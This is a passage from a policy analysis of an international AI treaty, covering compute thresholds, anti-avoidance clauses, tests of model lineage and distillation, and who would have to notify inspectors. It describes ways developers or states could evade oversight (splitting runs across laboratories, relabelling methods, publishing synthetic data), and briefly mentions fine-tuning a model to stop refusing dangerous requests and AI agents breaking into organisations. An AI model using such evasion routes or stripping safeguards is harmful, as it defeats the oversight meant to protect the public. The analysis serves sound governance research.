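California's SB 53 adopted only part of this idea. Its $500 million revenue test applies only to companies already above 10^26 operations, so it adds heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but doesn't cover any new companies. A rule based on revenue alone would cover Cursor, which passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in late 2025. Under SB 53, Composer 2.5 would not make Cursor a frontier developer, because it used roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

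According to IT之家, McCandlish of Anthropic also thinks regulators should look beyond the size of a single run and consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a rule of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for research that makes models more capable. That share is 64% in their example disclosure, and they estimate the effects of a 15% cap.

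Such a cap would slow work on all of a company's models, including derived ones, but it wouldn't set a limit for any single model. A company with a million H100s running at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Fifteen per cent of that is 1.9 × 10^27, enough for 19 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research, by about a year. They think this delay is probably insufficient without a more durable policy.

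Revenue and spending are poor tests for a treaty because a state laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, and the same work costs different amounts in different countries. Computing capacity is easier to compare. A treaty could define a large developer as any organisation that owns or rents more than a given number of chips, and count laboratories that work on the same state programme as one organisation. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, inspectors would already have a record of the chips in monitored facilities.

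No size threshold will cover third parties who modify public weights, because modifying a model can take very little compute. Fine-tuning s1, for example, took 16 H100s for 26 minutes. A treaty can address such cases only by requiring the company that publishes the original model to test, before release, how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning that takes little compute. The company could try the methods known at the time, but someone may find a better one a year later, when the weights are already public.

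### Permitted training methods

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues restricts methods as well as compute. It would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A list of permitted training methods restricts individual runs in a similar way. A developer may use any method on the list but needs approval for any other.

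Suppose a treaty in 2024 had listed pre-training, ordinary fine-tuning and training on human preferences as the methods allowed without approval. DeepSeek would have needed approval for the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, however much compute it used. A list of banned methods would probably have missed it, because few regulators would have known to include it. Anyone can also learn from a list of bans which methods are the most promising.

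The draft already gives inspectors the training code for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so they could check the method before approving a run. They see nothing of runs below that threshold, so enforcing a rule on methods for a run as small as the one that trained DeepSeek's Qwen student would have depended on DeepSeek reporting itself or on a whistleblower.

The boundaries between methods are also unclear. On-policy distillation can count as distillation or as reinforcement learning, and the developer would choose whichever name was on the permitted list. It would work better to list descriptions of what the code does, such as "updates weights using scores from an automatic checker", than names. Even then, the technical body would have to review every small improvement to an optimiser, and new safety techniques would also have to wait for approval. A permitted list is easiest to justify under a treaty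 meant to stop progress. Under a treaty that only requires notification, using an unlisted method could lead to a review instead.

### A general anti-avoidance clause

Drafters can't foresee every arrangement that meets the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on proxies as "governance misspecification". It notes that legal theorists generally accept that a rule's purpose should guide its interpretation. Tax law goes further by making purpose a rule in itself.

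Canada's income tax law has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Courts ask whether an arrangement produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer entered into it to get that benefit, and whether it abused the purpose of the law. They infer the taxpayer's reason from the facts, so nobody has to prove what the taxpayer was thinking.

One Canadian tax case involved a numerical line much like a compute threshold. Deans Knight Income Corporation had about C$90 million of unused losses and deductions. Canadian law prevents a company from using these after someone else acquires control, which normally means more than half the votes. An investor obtained rights to 35% of the voting shares and 79% of the equity, and a contract limited what the company could do. The Tax Court found no abuse, the Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled seven to one against the company.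 Two years earlier, in *Alta Energy*, the court had ruled six to three for a company that used a Luxembourg structure to avoid Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million.

A similar clause would help with the EU's exemption for public synthetic data. In the earlier example, a developer could reduce its total from 1.06 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing text it had generated. If it published the text in an obscure place just before the notification deadline, inspectors could infer that avoiding the rule was a main purpose. If it released the same text as a well-documented resource for researchers, it could argue convincingly that avoidance was not a main purpose. Efficient training would not normally be an abuse, because a threshold is supposed to exempt models that need little compute. It is harder to judge a developer that chooses a smaller base model and heavier reinforcement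 learning when this both costs less and improves its legal position.

Canadian taxpayers can take such questions through three levels of court, with decades of decisions to rely on. A new AI treaty would have neither, and each government could accuse the other's most efficient developers of avoidance. The clause should therefore have limited consequences and give developers a way to get an answer in advance:

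*If it is reasonable to conclude that a main purpose of an arrangement was to keep a model outside a rule of this Agreement, and the result defeats the purpose of that rule, the rule applies as it would have without the arrangement. This does not apply if the developer described the arrangement to the technical body beforehand and received its written approval.*

This brings the model back under the ordinary rules but doesn't punish anyone. The parties could keep penalties for developers that conceal facts.

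### Whether to drop compute thresholds

Some critics would rely entirely on other triggers. Ball made an early case for this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, before his work with Ramakrishnan. The article points out that compute costs money, so developers try to use less of it even without regulation. US banking rules depend on a bank's size, which most banks want to increase, whereas a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. The article also mentions the Japanese company Sakana AI, which used very little compute to merge open models into one that outperformed them on benchmarks.

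Ball argued that if legislators keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, even though smaller ones soon reach the same abilities. A threshold left unchanged would eventually cover much of the industry. Caputo (2025) adds that thresholds worked well when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training, because regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs. Caputo says this period seems to be ending.

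These arguments are stronger now than when Ball and Caputo made them, but one of Ball's premises has weakened. Ball's article cited a "lack of manifest harms" as a reason not to burden the industry, and AI agents have since broken into outside organisations. Ball opposed compute thresholds only as a trigger for regulation, and would have kept them for reporting.

The usual reply is that compute works as a first filter. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable approach at present. Regulators do need some filter, because a team testing one model a day would take 219 years to test the 80,000 Llama variants on Hugging Face.

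But a filter only lets regulators test models above the threshold and release the harmless ones from further duties. Dangerous models below the threshold go untested. A treaty therefore also needs triggers that can apply to models with low compute totals. Meeting either the compute threshold or one of these triggers should be enough to bring a model under the treaty, whereas California required both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Each added trigger will bring in some harmless models, so meeting one alone should lead only to a review. Banning an individual model below the compute ceiling should also require a test result.

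## Establish whether one model was derived from another

Most of the rules proposed so far depend on a model's lineage. If a company claims to have trained a model from scratch but started from someone else's weights, the model's compute total will be too low, and nothing in the register will connect the model to its parent. Inspectors can check the claim against the company's records or test the model itself.

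### Records and registers

Public records of model parentage are patchy. Hugging Face lets people name a model's parent when they upload it, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

The MIRI draft would give inspectors far more access. Under Article IV(2), a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP has to give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to its code and all its training data, with a log of who looked at what. The body can refuse the run if the access is inadequate. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The body can also request further documents and copies of the model at any stage, including the finished version, and it can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities.

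Article IV(2) doesn't expressly require the developer to name the model's parent. A treaty should require this, because training code usually shows which file of weights a run starts from but not where that file came from.

The digital fingerprints in the list of runs proposed for merged models would help establish derivation. Each fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file of weights. If the fingerprint at the end of one run matches the fingerprint at the start of the next, the second run started from the weights the first produced. A developer that files these fingerprints during training can't easily invent a different history later.

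Matching codes don't prove that the declared training took place. To check that it did, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of it. For example, a verifier could start from one saved copy of the model, repeat a stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. This would require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

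None of these records would exist for a run as small as the one that trained DeepSeek's Qwen student, so inspectors would have to rely on the model itself.

### Trade secrets and state security

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese laboratories would have to open their code and data to inspectors from the other country. Inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices. According to the notes, the safeguards should protect trade secrets, classified data, and personal, medical and banking information.

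These safeguards protect data better than ideas. A valuable training method may take only a few lines of code, which an inspector can remember. The Technical Body also shares information about declared runs with both governments. Anyone who stole a copy of the finished model from the Technical Body would have the whole product. Military laboratories would have even more reason to object, since their training data could reveal what they know or plan to do. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information but think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk.

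Inspectors can check whether one model's weights came from another's by running a comparison program inside the developer's facility and taking away only the result. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area on a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. They warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible, and compares this standard with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

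### Comparing weights

The available tests need different kinds of access, and no single test covers every derived model.

| What the tester examines | Access needed | Fine-tuned models | Merged models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | Both models' weights | Works | Works if the tester has the likely parents | Can't detect the teacher |
| Similarity of answers | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Usually works | Little evidence | Little evidence |
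| Traces of the parent's training order | The parent's training data in order, and the suspect's output probabilities | Works | Works for averaged models | Little evidence |
| Shift toward a teacher's answers | The student's output probabilities, an earlier version of it, and the teacher's answers | – | – | Often works |
| A teacher's watermark | The student's text and a way to detect the watermark | – | – | Works if the teacher had a watermark |

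Weight comparisons work because training starts from random numbers and leaves some of that initial pattern in place, such as the arbitrary order of the units within a layer. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model came from the other, the tenth unit tends to match the tenth unit, whereas the matches between unrelated models come out in random order. The test gives a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

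Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what its parent, Llama 2, was trained on. A more flexible version works across architectures, and its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

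Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the numbers that two models use to represent the same tokens. They tested five methods, allowing each 1% false positives. Their own found all the related models, an earlier weight comparison called HuRef found 94.3%, and the weakest found 37.4%. Their method also identified which layers of SOLAR-10.7B, an enlarged model, its developer had copied from Mistral 7B. But it can't identify the closest relative among several related models, and it treats two models as related even if they only started from the same random numbers.

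Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of a full 15-gigabyte model. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model, because averaging the weights averages the samples too. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, compared with the 36%, 34% and 30% published by the model's maker. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were almost alike. The tool found no parent for SOLAR-10.7B because it can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) describes another way to compare weights, which distinguished related from unrelated models better than earlier methods in trials that included merged and enlarged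 models.

### Comparing answers

Inspectors may not have access to the weights if a developer only offers its model online. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated models, and records the first token of each answer. If the suspect model's first tokens match those of one possible parent significantly more often than those of any other model, the test identifies that model as the parent.

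Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. Two medical models trained on similar texts can give similar answers without being related, while heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship. The test also needs a good set of unrelated models for comparison. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four unrelated models on their more varied collection, fewer than one in ten of the parents it identified were correct.

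The developer's records of the parent's training data and its order allow a much stronger test. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) measures the probabilities the suspect model assigns to passages from that data, and checks whether they rise with the order in which the parent was trained on the passages. An unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order. In trials on more than 40 fine-tuned models, including some made by averaging, the test gave p-values of 10^-8 or lower for all but six.

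The same method indicated that the developers of Pythia 2.8B, a public model, had trained it on a different version of the data than they had documented. Pythia is a research project with openly published data, so the discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean the developers were hiding anything.

Kuditipudi and colleagues note that many developers won't publish their training data because of copyright or competition. Under the MIRI draft, developers would have to show this data to the Technical Body, which could run the test on site without publishing anything.

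To add up compute along a whole lineage, inspectors need to find every ancestor, not just the nearest one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 455 small models, but the longest chains in the benchmark have three steps. The legal publisher in the earlier example would create a twelve-step chain in a year.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

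Distillation into a different architecture is the hardest case, because the student shares no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect distillation. A weight test on the Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 could identify Qwen as the parent but not R1 as the teacher.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a student with an earlier version of the same model and measure which teacher's answers have become more probable. They tested 19 students they had distilled themselves and seven public ones. When the true teacher was among the candidates, the method ranked it first for all 26 students.

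Deciding whether a model was distilled at all was harder. The method detected 13 of the 19 students. Rawat and colleagues also tested it with the true teacher removed from the list. It never named another model as the teacher if they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, but it did so in 5 of 19 cases if the teacher was new to the method. It did better on the public models, detecting all six students that DeepSeek made from R1 and missing only s1.1-32B, which other developers had trained on R1's answers.

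The method failed completely on the public students when Rawat and colleagues had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning. This seriously limits its use in assessing the American accusations against Chinese developers, because companies often hide the reasoning of their closed models. In another experiment, the method identified the teacher after the student had trained on 32 examples. A positive result therefore can't show whether a developer used enough of the teacher's output to exceed the 10^21 FLOP floor proposed earlier.

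The developer of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by adding a watermark, a slight preference for certain tokens that a reader wouldn't notice. A student trained on the teacher's text picks up the same preference. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) distilled two watermarked teachers into students with a different architecture and detected the watermark in 79% and 81% of the students' texts. For students of unwatermarked teachers, the rates were 1.4% and 1.3%.

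A watermark passes to a student model only if the student learns from the marked material. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a mark that appears in a teacher's answers to school mathematics problems. When 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples were such problems, 57 of 100 test answers showed the mark, above the 22 needed for a positive result. When the training data included none of these problems, no answers showed the mark. Rawat and colleagues add that later training can weaken or remove a watermark. Developers also cannot watermark text that others have already collected.

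*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that uses the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or training data. Such a test would be useful if the teacher's developer refused to cooperate.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the attention weights varied within each layer and compared the two models' curves. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the correlation was 0.927, versus roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models.

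Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model and that its team had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. HonestAGI's analysis then went offline, and the argument continued in the press with no neutral party able to repeat the measurements. Zhang and Goldstein's revised paper of February 2026 still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin.

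The correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean there was a 92.7% chance that Huawei copied Qwen. Interpreting it requires knowing how often unrelated models score above 0.9, which a range from a limited set of comparisons can't establish. A treaty inspector could have asked Huawei for its earliest saved copies of Pangu. If Huawei had started from random weights, those copies would have performed very badly and borne no resemblance to Qwen.

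Whether a model's lineage matters legally would depend on the treaty. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-14B on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 32-billion-parameter version, it used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to Pangu's total would push Pangu past a notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if Huawei's own training had used at least 8.5 × 10^24. Lineage could matter much more under a treaty like the MIRI draft. If Qwen predated the treaty, any further training of it would fall under the lower limit for post-training. Inspectors should check whether establishing lineage would change anyone's duties before they start an international dispute over it.

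### False positives among thousands of models

Suppose inspectors test 10,000 models that have no connection with a registered parent, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 models wrongly flagged

Suppose another 50 models do derive from that parent and the test finds 94% of them. The inspectors then have 47 correct matches and 100 false ones, so about two thirds of the developers they contact will have done nothing wrong.

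The number of false matches grows with the number of parent models on the register. If the register lists 100 parents and inspectors compare each of the 10,000 models with all of them, they make a million comparisons and get about 10,000 false matches, an average of one per model.

Inspectors can keep false matches rare by requiring a p-value below 10^-8. A million comparisons would then produce only 0.01 false matches on average. The tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues and the simpler tests by Zhu and colleagues can be used with this threshold because their p-values are exact under stated assumptions. Most other methods have been tested on too few comparisons. Even a test with no false positives in 107 comparisons could have a false positive rate of nearly 3%.

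A tiny p-value makes coincidence very unlikely but doesn't show which model came first. Two similar models may both derive from a third that neither developer declared, or someone may have tested the wrong file. Inspectors need dated records to settle these questions.

### Standard and burden of proof

International bodies already use different standards of proof for different purposes. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it let Britain rely more heavily on inference because Albania controlled the waters where British ships had struck mines. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is stricter on the inspected state, because the agency's board can act if inspectors can't verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, even if they can't prove a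 diversion.

AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models. A treaty could therefore let a technical test shift the burden to the developer, while requiring much more before anyone accuses a state:

*If a test with a published error rate indicates that a model derives from a registered model, the technical body may require the developer's training records and early checkpoints. Unless the developer shows that another origin is more likely, the rules apply as if the model were derived. A finding that a Party has broken this Agreement requires clear and convincing evidence of at least two kinds, including a test that experts chosen by the Party have been able to repeat.*

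For fine-tuned and merged models, the technical body could require a p-value of 10^-8 or less in the initial test. Detecting distillation is less reliable. The method of Rawat and colleagues has a false-positive rate of 26% for unfamiliar teachers, so a positive result would justify a request for records but shouldn't shift the burden of proof. A watermark found in most of a student's texts, and in hardly any from comparable models, would be much stronger evidence.

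Hobbyists often don't keep early checkpoints, so some won't be able to prove where a model came from. The clause would then add the suspected parent's compute to the model's total, which could lead to extra duties or a review. The missing files alone would not justify a penalty.

A finding against the United States or China would also need political support. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections. The Council initially consists of those two countries and makes its proactive decisions by consensus. As written, the article means either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories, however strong the technical evidence.

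## Test the draft on sample models and count whom it reaches

Inspections and lineage tests are worth their cost only if the treaty covers the right models in the first place. A drafter can check this by applying several rules to the same models and seeing who would have to notify the technical body. The comparison below uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP throughout and five rules:

- Single run: the developer's own run exceeds the threshold.
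- Cumulative: all the runs behind the weights exceed it in total, counting shared ancestors once.
- Teacher: the cumulative total also includes the training of any distillation teacher.
- One-third: the cumulative total exceeds the threshold, but a modifier has to notify only after adding more than a third of the compute behind the model it received.
- Capability: the cumulative total exceeds the threshold, or the model scores at least as well as OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024.

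The hospital in the table fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens of medical notes. The student, the merge and the chain are the examples described earlier. xAI trained Grok-3 from scratch, using about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Each verdict applies to whoever last changed the model.

| Model | Largest run by the last developer | Cumulative total | Single run | Cumulative | Teacher | One-third | Capability |
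|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fine-tune | 2.4 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8B student of Llama 3.1 405B | 4.8 × 10^21 | 8.6 × 10^22 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Merge of two branches | 8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Chain of three modifications | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.76 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
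| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hospital has to notify under three of the rules, although it contributed less than 0.001% of the compute. At Pistillo and Villalobos's rate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, its run would cost about $240. Its duties depend on which model it downloaded, because none of the rules would cover it if it had started from the 70-billion-parameter model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

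The teacher rule covers a weak student but misses a strong one. The 8-billion-parameter student learned from only 100 billion tokens, but the rule adds all of Llama's compute to its total. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student came within seven points of o1 on AIME 2024, yet its total is only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP even with its teacher's compute included, and none of the five rules covers it.

R1's verdict under the teacher rule also depends on what DeepSeek declares. US security agencies allege that DeepSeek trained on the output of American models. If R1's training data included answers from GPT-4o, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, the verdict would become "Yes".

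The one-third rule is unclear for the merge because a merged model has no single starting point. If the starting point is the base model, the company has to notify, because the two branches together added 37.5% to its compute. The company doesn't have to notify if the starting point is either finished branch, because the other branch added only 16%.

Only the capability trigger covers R1, and only narrowly. R1 beat o1 by 0.6 points, less than the 3.3 points that each of the contest's 30 problems is worth. The parties could make the trigger less sensitive to small score differences by setting it ten points below o1. That would also cover the Qwen student, but it would cover Alibaba's distilled 8-billion-parameter model too. A hospital that fine-tuned R1 on its notes might also have to notify, even with a compute total below 10^25, because its model might keep most of R1's mathematical ability.

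### Models above the threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will release above different compute thresholds. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided that training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead based three scenarios for 2030 on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models per year.

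| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, count for April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, count for mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | – |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 103–306, median 165 | 45–148, median 81 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | – | 61, 235 or 528, by scenario |

Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and assume that training runs will keep growing quickly. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the figures in the right-hand column may be too high. The counts are also uncertain because developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI often estimates a language model's compute from its test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose compute was known.

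None of these figures systematically includes derived models. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base. Its list of 33 models leaves out fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B but has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which apparently share a base model. Kumar and Manning say that more models could fall under EU or US rules than they forecast if those rules also apply to companies that modify models.

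Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady but would not suit a treaty that limits capability.

A treaty based on single runs would affect very few organisations. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers headquartered in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia.

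### Derived models on Hugging Face

The number of derived models is far larger, though nobody knows it exactly. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg downloaded the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and linked each one to the parent named in its tags. They found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, in families up to nearly 40 generations deep. This method misses undeclared parents, so the true number is higher.

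A broader meaning of "derived" gives a much larger figure. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3.02 million links in a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face, including merges, quantised copies and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model). Bin Adil and Aamir report that the site had 2.9 million repositories by July 2026.

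Most of these models would stay outside a threshold of 10^25 FLOP even under the cumulative rule, because their ancestors are too small. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

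The cumulative rule would mainly add the descendants of large models with public weights. A rough calculation shows how many that could be. Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. Suppose that a fifth of the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast have public weights, and that each has as many descendants as Granite:

33 × 146 ≈ 4,800 derived models

The treaty would then cover about 5,000 models instead of 165. The true number could be much lower or higher, since very large models are expensive to fine-tune but can attract more interest than Granite.

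A lower threshold would increase the number much more. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is above that threshold. Many people can modify a model that small, and a cumulative rule would cover every fine-tuned version of it. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), people were adding more than 100,000 models to Hugging Face each month. If a treaty covered one in a hundred of them, the technical body would receive more than 1,000 notifications a month.

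The people responsible are also harder to assign to a state. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records and found a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of downloads and those from international or online groups for another 23.8%. More than half of these downloads were therefore of models with no clear home country, and a government can enforce a treaty only against people it can identify as being in its jurisdiction. The figures include image generators and other models that a treaty might not cover.

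### The cost to other countries

Supporters of a treaty can tell most governments that it will barely affect them. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that the MIRI draft would preserve current, safe uses of AI. They chose a monitoring threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident and a limit on chip clusters above what individuals normally own.

A wide definition makes that argument much harder to defend. Suppose a treaty combined the cumulative rule with the MIRI draft's inspections, and counted the original training of public models. A university hospital in Brazil that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to its patients' notes. Brazil would initially have no seat on the Executive Council that oversees the technical body. The hospital's own fine-tuning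 run is far too small to need approval under the draft as written.

Existing inspection systems are also much smaller. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities. For AI, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the EU sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers. A treaty that covered 5,000 models, many of them from small organisations, would either need a much larger inspectorate or leave most of its rules unenforced.

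The burden would fall disproportionately on small organisations. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to assess the risks of its own changes. A country whose universities and companies only modify models would take on these burdens without gaining any control over the laboratories that build the largest models. It might reasonably refuse to join the treaty, and developers could then move their work there.

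The argument for a wide definition is that states can easily get around a narrow one. Under the single-run rule, a government could have ten laboratories train the same weights in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, nine times the threshold, with no reportable run. Knowing this, a rival government would have little reason to limit its own training. Scher and colleagues think even one violation could be catastrophic, so for them a treaty with such a gap would fail in its main purpose.

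Williams and colleagues raise a similar concern about domestic law, where rules that apply only to the original developer can lose much of their effect if someone downstream undoes the model's safety training.

Both sides have a good argument, but they concern different actors. Each laboratory in the state programme adds 37,500 times as much compute as the hospital. A treaty can impose duties on the laboratories and exempt the hospital if it uses cumulative compute to decide whether a model is covered, and the compute each party added to decide that party's duties.

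### Keeping small modifiers out

The simplest way to do this is to set a minimum amount of added compute. For a notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a drafter could exempt anyone who has added less than 10^23 FLOP to a model. Training on that scale costs about $100,000 at the rate used above, which is more than most universities or hospitals would spend on fine-tuning. Each company in the chain of modifications added at least 24 times that minimum compute, so none would be exempt.

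To prevent splitting, the minimum has to apply to everything that a developer and its partners have added to the lineage. The IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards agreement takes a similar approach. A country can ask to exempt small quantities of nuclear material from inspection, including up to one kilogram of plutonium and similar materials. That limit applies to the country's total, so a country can't exempt a large stock by dividing it into small lots.

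The treaty could also exempt narrow uses. Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities its director considers safe. These exceptions can include training above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, with oversight. But the United States or China could veto any exception, which does little to reassure a third country. A list of exempt uses agreed in an annex would be more predictable.

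An exemption based on use is also a poor guide to what the model can do. A language model fine-tuned on medical notes may still write software as well as it did before. People also put models to new uses. Laufer and colleagues found that the recorded task, such as generating text or classifying images, changed in 23% of the parent-child pairs they could compare. An exemption for a medical model should therefore end when someone modifies it for another purpose, and it should not apply to a model that meets the capability trigger.

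The treaty could place most duties on the first developer, which usually has more money and knows the model better. Williams and colleagues expect such rules to be necessary, for example to make the first developer build in safeguards or restrict certain modifications. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also warn that the first developer can't predict every modification and might respond by restricting harmless ones.

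Licence terms give the first developer little control once the weights are public. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. The new licences tended to be more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. The child's description was also about half as long as its parent's on average. People who drop licence terms and documentation would probably not pass on compute totals reliably either, so the treaty's register should hold the totals for large public models.

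This approach would place much of the responsibility on a few Chinese companies. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives that named one of their tracked models as the parent and had more than five downloads, excluding copies repackaged to run on personal computers. In February 2026, 69% of the derivatives they counted were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. China might object to carrying most of the duties for models that people modify elsewhere, but inspections would be much easier to organise with few first developers.

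A clause could combine the minimum with a duty on the developer named in the register:

*A person who modifies a covered model need not notify the technical body if they, their affiliates and their partners have added fewer than 10^23 operations to its lineage. This exemption does not apply if they know, or should know, that the change raised the model's score on a capability test above that of the registered model. Before releasing a model's weights, its registered developer must test what such small changes could make it do.*

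If the treaty adds this clause to the capability rule, the hospital no longer has to notify, whether it starts from Llama or from R1. The merge, the chain, R1 and Grok-3 remain covered. DeepSeek's Qwen student is still below both the compute threshold and the capability trigger, but it would appear in the separate student register proposed earlier.

The clause would also exempt someone who spent $240 training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. No compute minimum can distinguish that person from the hospital, so once the weights are public, the treaty would have to rely on national criminal law.
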